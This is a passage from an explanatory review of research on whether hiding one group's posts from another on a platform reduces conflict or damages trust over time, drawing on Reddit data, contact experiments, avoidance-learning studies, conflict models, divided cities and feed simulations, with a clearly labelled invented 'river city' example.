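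The researchers defined a person's home as the group of communities where that person commented most. They then compared the comments that the same 1,560 people made at home and elsewhere. The share of comments that opposed the other country rose from 34.2% at home to 38.0% elsewhere, while the share that insulted or attacked a particular person or group fell from 8.8% to 7.9%. A conflict metric based on abuse would have shown a slight improvement away from home.

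People with a more combative commenting history also commented more often in the other side's communities. The researchers looked for a distinct type of user who brought a conciliatory tone to the other side and didn't find one. They conclude that a platform that promoted cross-community comments as a sign of constructive behaviour would mostly be promoting "incursions".

This evidence is observational, and users chose when to comment outside their home community. Someone may visit the other side's forum because a headline has made her furious. Users also find more to oppose in a forum full of opponents, and opposing Pakistan's government in an argument is not the same as disliking Pakistanis. Only 24% of the comments that the more active users posted outside their home community went from an India-centred community to the Pakistan-centred one or the other way, and most of the rest involved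 the general forums.

The votes on these comments are more discouraging. Commenters sympathetic to Pakistan had about twice the odds of scoring below the median as civil, India-leaning commenters. People who asked many questions also tended to score badly. If Reddit's users buried a sincere question from the other side, the person who asked would get no answer and have little reason to try again. Khare and colleagues suggest guaranteeing such comments a period of visibility, though they concede that this would also protect provocateurs.

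Other research they review found better results from contact across group lines. On r/politics, an American forum, replies that expressed warmth toward the other side tended to get a positive response. India and Pakistan were exchanging missiles during one of the crises, so it would be surprising if strangers had become friends then.

### Why the results differ

Seeing another group in a feed appears to do much less than meeting its members. The best estimates of the effect of added exposure range from zero to a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and they depend on what people saw. The studies differ in several ways at once, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

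Getting a reply seems to matter most, since the large improvements all come from conversations. Santoro and Broockman's experiments show that the topic can determine whether a conversation helps. People could also reply on Reddit, but in public, with strangers voting on every remark. A platform that wanted to preserve something like contact would therefore do better to protect civil exchanges between two people than to maximize the number of posts each group sees from the other.

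Readers do not consistently respond better to ordinary members of a group than to its politicians and media. Politicians and commentators made Republicans more conservative, but ordinary Palestinians' posts changed nobody's mind in West Jerusalem, and partisan news outlets slightly improved how Americans felt about the other party. The subject of a post may matter more than who wrote it. If so, posts that avoid the dispute are the most likely to improve readers' feelings toward the group.

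Choice may explain why Levy found a benefit and Weiss and colleagues did not. Levy's participants chose whether to subscribe, while the Jerusalem posts appeared in people's feeds without their asking. People who accept an offer of news from the other side are probably more open to it already, so both results could hold in the same city. An east-bank user who follows the baker has shown that she wants to hear from him. A platform has much less reason to hide his posts from her than to hide a stranger's, yet Facebook was filtering out this kind of chosen exposure.

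The value of a feed also depends on what people would know of each other without it. An American Democrat who sees fewer Republicans on Facebook may still work with several. In Bosnia, losing Facebook seemed to do harm only in towns where people rarely met the other groups. The river city, where each bank is home almost entirely to one group, looks more like those towns. If the Bosnian pattern is real, hiding the other bank's posts would do the most damage in places like the river city, and a trial among supporters of American parties would probably miss that damage.

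## Does separation damage cohesion over the years?

Nobody has tracked the users of separated feeds for years. The best evidence on whether separation does lasting damage comes from research on how people learn about groups they avoid, places where groups separated or mixed decades ago, and simulations.

### Why bad impressions last

People who expect a bad encounter tend to avoid it, so they never find out whether they were right. An east-bank woman who wrongly thinks west-bank shopkeepers overcharge will shop on her own side, where she never sees a price that might change her mind. Her neighbour, who wrongly trusts every west-bank shopkeeper, shops there each week and soon meets one who cheats her. False bad expectations can therefore last longer than false good ones, even if both are equally common at the start.

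In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004), 88 students played a computer game in which they had to survive on a planet of beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating a good bean added 10 units of energy and eating a bad one took away 10, but students learned nothing about the beans they left uneaten. After seeing 36 beans three times each, they correctly classified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. In a second experiment, with 208 students, this gap disappeared for the roughly half who were also told what each rejected bean would have done.

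Telling students what they had missed corrected their opinions of the beans they had already seen, but not their bias against new ones. They still tended to judge an unfamiliar bean as bad if it was equally similar to good and bad ones.

Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, pointed out that people keep dealing with those they like and drop those they don't, so bad first impressions are more stable than good ones. Bad impressions are more likely to change where people keep meeting anyway, as colleagues on a hospital ward do. In five studies, Allidina and Cunningham (2021), in *Avoidance Begets Avoidance*, found that bad early encounters with some members of a group could make participants avoid the whole group. Each act of avoidance made the next more likely, and early evidence suggested that this could happen without any change in what people said they believed. For example,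 an east-bank woman might tell a survey that west-bank people are fine but still never cross the bridge.

Avoidance can also seem to work when it does nothing. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two identical bags after a misleading start that made one bag look better. When draws could only lose money but usually didn't, people still thought their favoured bag was safer after 84 free choices, but they corrected the mistake when losses were common. The researchers suggest that people credit a run without losses to their own choice of bag. Similarly, someone who mutes the west bank and has a quiet month may credit the muting, although the month might have been quiet anyway.

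The false impression did not persist in a parallel experiment where people could only win money, so it is unclear how widely the effect applies. The bias that remained was also small, and the stakes were a few pounds.

This argument is weaker for feeds, because scrolling past a stranger's post, unlike eating a bean, teaches a person hardly anything definite. If the feed mostly shows the west bank's angriest residents, seeing more of them would make an east-bank user's beliefs less accurate. Bad encounters can also start the avoidance. In Britain, Meleady and Forder (*When contact goes wrong*, 2019) found that people who had negative contact with European immigrants tended to avoid them later. A feed full of insults could therefore create a false impression, and a feed that hides the other group could preserve it. The learning argument supports showing people a fair sample of the other group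 more than a large one.

### Software can make the same mistake

A ranking system can get stuck in the same way, as happened with the west-bank baker, whose low score hid his posts from the readers who could have corrected it. One bad week might be enough. If two in 1,000 east-bank users report him during a riot, his posts drop out of their feeds, and the system can't collect data in quieter months to show that the reports have stopped. If it had instead underestimated how often users would report him, it would have kept showing his posts, collected the reports and corrected its estimate.

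Eiser, Fazio and colleagues explored this asymmetry with a small neural network in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, and false negative beliefs lasted longer there too. Software can also reach a false conclusion about a group without a bad encounter. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) simulated an agent that asks for help 40 times, each time choosing among four groups whose members all help 90% of the time. The agent chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing what has worked so far against trying something else.

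The agent starts by rating every group at 0.5. If the first person it asks is from the red group and helps, red's rating rises to 0.67 while the others stay at 0.5. That makes the agent more likely to choose red again, and another success raises the rating to 0.75. Across 50 simulations, the agent dealt mostly with one group and rated it above the others, although all four were identical. An agent that chose at random estimated the groups more accurately. In two online experiments with 2,404 people, participants formed similar false impressions.

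The agent succeeded in getting help about nine times in ten, so it had little reason to learn about the other three groups. A feed rewarded for few hostile incidents could likewise meet its target for years even if its estimate of how one bank would react to the other was badly wrong.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a related problem called exposure bias. Users can react only to what they see, so when nobody responds to a post, the system can't tell whether people weren't interested or never saw it. They warn that a one-off correction may fail because the feedback loop continues and can bring the imbalance back. Engineers have tried training recommenders on long-run outcomes, but the data are sparse and arrive late. A system that learns from this week's reports can't account for trust that people lose over five years.

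The human trap and the software trap could also reinforce each other. East-bank users who rarely see west-bank posts may react worse to the few they do see, which would give the system grounds to show them even fewer. Nobody has demonstrated this in a real feed.

### Trade and trust

Separation could also weaken trust by stopping trade between groups. *War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2012) models two ethnic groups whose members meet at random and decide whether to trade cooperatively. The trade is based on the stag hunt, a game in which both partners gain if both cooperate, but a person who cooperates alone loses.

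Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest deal earns each merchant 4, a merchant whose partner cheats loses 2, and walking away earns nothing. If *p* is the share of honest merchants on the other side, trading pays when

4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0

which means when *p* is above one third. A merchant who believes that 40% of the other side are honest will trade. If a riot convinces her that the figure is 30%, she will stop. If everyone does the same, no deals remain from which anyone could learn that the true figure is still 40%.

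In the model, groups that trade less have less to lose from war, so they are more likely to fight again, which lowers trust further. Even an accidental war, perhaps started by a belligerent minority, can begin this cycle, which Rohner and colleagues call a war trap. They conclude that peacekeeping troops alone have no lasting effect, and that forcing groups apart "may even be harmful" because it prevents the occasional trade that might slowly restore trust.

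Civil wars tend to recur. In data from 174 countries between 1949 and 2008, a country with a civil conflict in one five-year period was 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next. The figure fell to 30 points when Rohner and colleagues controlled for factors such as income, democracy and ethnic diversity. Where the share of people who said that most others can be trusted was about 15 points higher (one standard deviation), the chance of later conflict was 5 points lower. But that estimate rests on only 101 observations, and the survey asked about trust in people in general rather than in the other group. The researchers do not claim that it shows cause and effect.

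Hiding a post is far less disruptive than a war, and the bakery can still deliver across the bridge. The model applies best where people use the platform to find people to do business with. If an east-bank café owner would have found her flour supplier through a post, hiding it prevents a relationship that would have given both sides a reason to keep the peace. A platform that separated the groups could at least exempt job advertisements and items for sale, since these seldom lead to riots.

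### The river city over fifteen years

How much these mechanisms matter depends on how fast they work. The imagined platform began with 200 hostile incidents a day, and dropping three quarters of the posts shown across the river at random cut that to 50. Suppose that in a mixed feed people slowly get used to one another, so that the share of exposures that turn hostile falls by 5% a year. In a separated feed, people become strangers and the share rises by 10% a year, from 2% to 2.2% in the first year. After *t* years, the daily incidents are

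mixed = 200 × 0.95ᵗ

separated = 50 × 1.10ᵗ

| Years | Mixed feed | Separated feed | Separated feed, if the platform restored all exposure that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 155 | 81 | 322 |
| 10 | 120 | 130 | 519 |
| 15 | 93 | 209 | 835 |

The two feeds have equal numbers of daily incidents after about 9.5 years. A three-month trial would end with about 197 incidents a day in the mixed feed and 51 in the separated one, so separation would look far better. The separated feed's cumulative total would stay lower for nearly 18 years because it has so many fewer incidents early on. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years would have no selfish reason to choose the mixed feed.

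The incident count also doesn't show how separation has affected people. After five years the separated feed still has about half as many incidents as the mixed one, but each exposure is twice as likely to turn hostile, at 3.2% against 1.5%. If the platform restored exposure at that point, incidents would jump from 81 to 322. Its managers might take the jump as proof that the two banks can't share a feed, and so separate them again, even though separation caused most of the hostility in this example. Restoring exposure gradually, starting with the mildest posts, would make the jump smaller.

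This outcome depends almost entirely on the invented rates. If the mixed feed's line falls 1% a year and the separated feed's rises 2%, they cross after about 46 years. If both lines stay flat, they never cross. If a rest from quarrelling makes people less hostile, the separated feed could stay ahead throughout and reunite the banks more safely.

Nobody has measured these rates for any feed, though a platform that kept its random sample of 100 unfiltered exposures a day could. At a rate of 2%, about 730 of those exposures would turn hostile each year. If the rate grew by 10% a year, the annual count would reach about 880 after two years, an increase too large to attribute to chance. The platform would also need to compare its results with those from a similar city where the feed hadn't changed, since hostility might be rising everywhere.

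### Three divided capitals

In *Bounding Cities as a Means of Managing Conflict*, Bollens (2013) studied long-term separation in Sarajevo, Beirut and Jerusalem, partly through 80 interviews with politicians, planners, community representatives and academics. Bollens concluded that dividing groups can reduce violence in the short term but makes it harder for a city to rebuild relations between them.

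The short-term gain is clearest in Jerusalem, where Israel began building its separation wall in 2003. Palestinian bombers carried out 132 attacks in Israel from 2000 to 2004, killing 502 people, and 18 attacks from 2005 to 2011, killing 59. Attacks fell from about 26 a year to fewer than three. The wall doesn't explain the whole drop, because the second Palestinian uprising was ending and Israel had finished only about 60% of the route by 2011. In a 2004 survey of more than 1,200 Palestinians in the Jerusalem area, over 95% expected the wall to worsen the political climate and escalate the conflict. Over 46% said it cut them off from immediate family.

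The 1995 peace agreement drew a line just outside Sarajevo between Bosnia's Muslim-Croat Federation and its Serb Republic. The line has no wall or checkpoint, and a driver might notice only a road sign and a change of alphabet. Some 62,000 Serbs left the city in early 1996, when their districts were about to pass to the Federation, and many chose to resettle just across the line. The Serb share of the urban population fell from about 30% before the war to about 12%. East Sarajevo, once little more than a village, gained public investment and a university with 15,000 students, so people now had new institutions that depended on the separation.

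Bollens thought that this sorting might make Bosnia more stable for about a decade, then make its people less tolerant and less able to compromise. That resembles the invented example, but it is a judgement based on interviews and history, not a measurement. All three cities had also been through war or prolonged violence, which damages trust by itself.

Beirut's division most resembles a ranking rule because it is nearly invisible. Lebanon allocates parliamentary seats by religion, and most people vote in their ancestral village instead of where they live. Only about a fifth of Beirut's suburban residents can vote there, so neighbours of different religions who share a broken sewer can't elect someone together to repair it. But one person told Bollens that if Lebanon let people vote where they live, "there would be war", since the growing Shiite population could then decide elections in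 historically Christian districts. Groups can come to depend so heavily on separation that ending it becomes dangerous.

### Communities that mixed

Indonesia allows a better comparison. In the 1980s its government moved two million people into hundreds of new communities, and the migrants had little say in where they went. *Unity in Diversity?* (Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues, 2019) compared those communities a generation later. Where there were many small ethnic groups, people were more likely to speak the national language at home and to marry across ethnic lines. Where there were a few large groups, people became more attached to their own group. Both effects were weaker where the groups lived in separate parts of the village.

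This makes Indonesia hard to use as an argument against separation in the river city, which has two large groups. On this evidence, mixing them could deepen the divide, and keeping them somewhat apart might reduce it. But villagers compete for land and local office in a way that people reading each other's posts do not, so the harm may not carry over to a feed, and the benefit may not either.

The longest follow-up, *Childhood cross-ethnic exposure predicts political behavior seven decades later* (Brown, Enos and colleagues, 2021), linked the 1940 US census to modern voter records. White men who had grown up near Black neighbours were more likely to be registered Democrats more than 70 years later. This suggests that childhood proximity can have a lasting effect on political behaviour. But party registration is only a rough sign of attitudes to Black Americans, and parents who chose or accepted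 mixed neighbourhoods may have passed different politics on to their sons.

The best-known contrary evidence is Robert Putnam's *E Pluribus Unum* (2007), which drew on a survey of about 30,000 Americans. People in more diverse neighbourhoods trusted their neighbours less, including neighbours of their own ethnicity. Putnam described them as hunkering down, but expected this to fade as societies developed broader identities. Abascal and Baldassarri (2015) reanalysed the survey in *Love Thy Neighbor?* and attributed much of the pattern to diverse places having more poorer people and ethnic minorities, who tend to report less trust wherever they live. Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov (2020) pooled 87 studies in *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* and still found a small negative link between diversity and trust, strongest for trust in neighbours.

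Time may explain part of the disagreement. *Humans adapt to social diversity over time* (Ramos, Bennett and colleagues, 2019) used 22 years of data on religious diversity around the world. Increasing diversity was associated with lower trust and quality of life at first, but over the longer term the benefits of contact offset the loss. A platform that mixed two groups' feeds and measured trust after three months might therefore detect only the initial decline. However, diversity was not randomly assigned, and countries differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

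Surveys within countries also find both gains and losses from diversity. *Are diverse societies less cohesive?* found that Australians in more diverse areas volunteered less and felt less safe, but that contact between groups was linked to greater cohesion on several measures. *An Adaptationist Framework to Examine Intergroup Contact*, which draws on Canadian research, notes that diverse neighbourhoods bring more good encounters and more bad ones, and that the good normally outweigh the bad. A feed that over-represents bad encounters could upset that balance.

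People in less diverse places also seem to draw sharper distinctions between groups they seldom meet. Bownds (2020), in *As diversity increases, people paradoxically perceive social groups as more similar*, quotes research by Bai, Ramos and Fiske finding that stereotypes of different groups overlapped more in diverse countries and American states. This is a correlation, but the work on avoidance would predict it.

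Most of this research compares diverse places with uniform ones, but the river city is already diverse, and the platform's managers are deciding whether its two halves should see each other. Eric Uslaner argued in *Segregation and Mistrust* (2012) that low trust comes from diverse populations living apart, rather than from diversity itself. If he is right, some of Putnam's evidence would count against separation.

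### What simulations add

Simulations can run a feed for thousands of steps, but their results depend on the rules researchers give the simulated users. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, simulated 500 users with opinions between −1 and 1. A user moves toward posts within 0.45 of their own opinion and ignores all others. For example, a user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.5 and −0.4 ignores the second. If users move halfway toward posts they accept, this user shifts to 0.35. Users also sometimes unfollow an account they disagree with and follow a recommended one they agree with.

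When the software recommended posts with similar opinions, the network usually split into like-minded clusters before opinions moved apart. Polarization came later but became more intense than when the software recommended accounts with shared connections. Reposting worsened polarization by amplifying small differences, even though it carried posts beyond an author's followers. If real feeds behave this way, measuring polarization early would make the more harmful system look better.

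The model's rules nearly guarantee a split, because its users swap accounts they disagree with for ones they agree with and never the reverse. The split is therefore weak evidence about real users. The order of events is more informative, since the researchers did not build it in. But the model can't show whether seeing opponents does any good, because its users ignore every post that is too far from their own view. Time in the model also doesn't correspond to real time, so "later" could mean a month or a decade.

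In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of fixed rules to simulate how people change their opinions. Each simulated user has an opinion and a degree of stubbornness, reads other users' posts, and reports an updated opinion. The recommendation software either added connections between users or showed individual posts to extra people, favouring users with similar connections or views. With both methods, opinions generally became more spread out and more extreme than without recommendations, by up to 0.12 on measures that run from 0 to 1.

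No simple formula produces that result, but it depends on a language model's prediction of how a person would respond to a post. The software added exposure and never hid anyone's posts, so the experiment did not test separation. The simulated users accept every suggested connection and remember nothing from one post to the next, so they can't build trust through repeated dealings or lose it when those dealings stop, which is the change that matters most in the river city.
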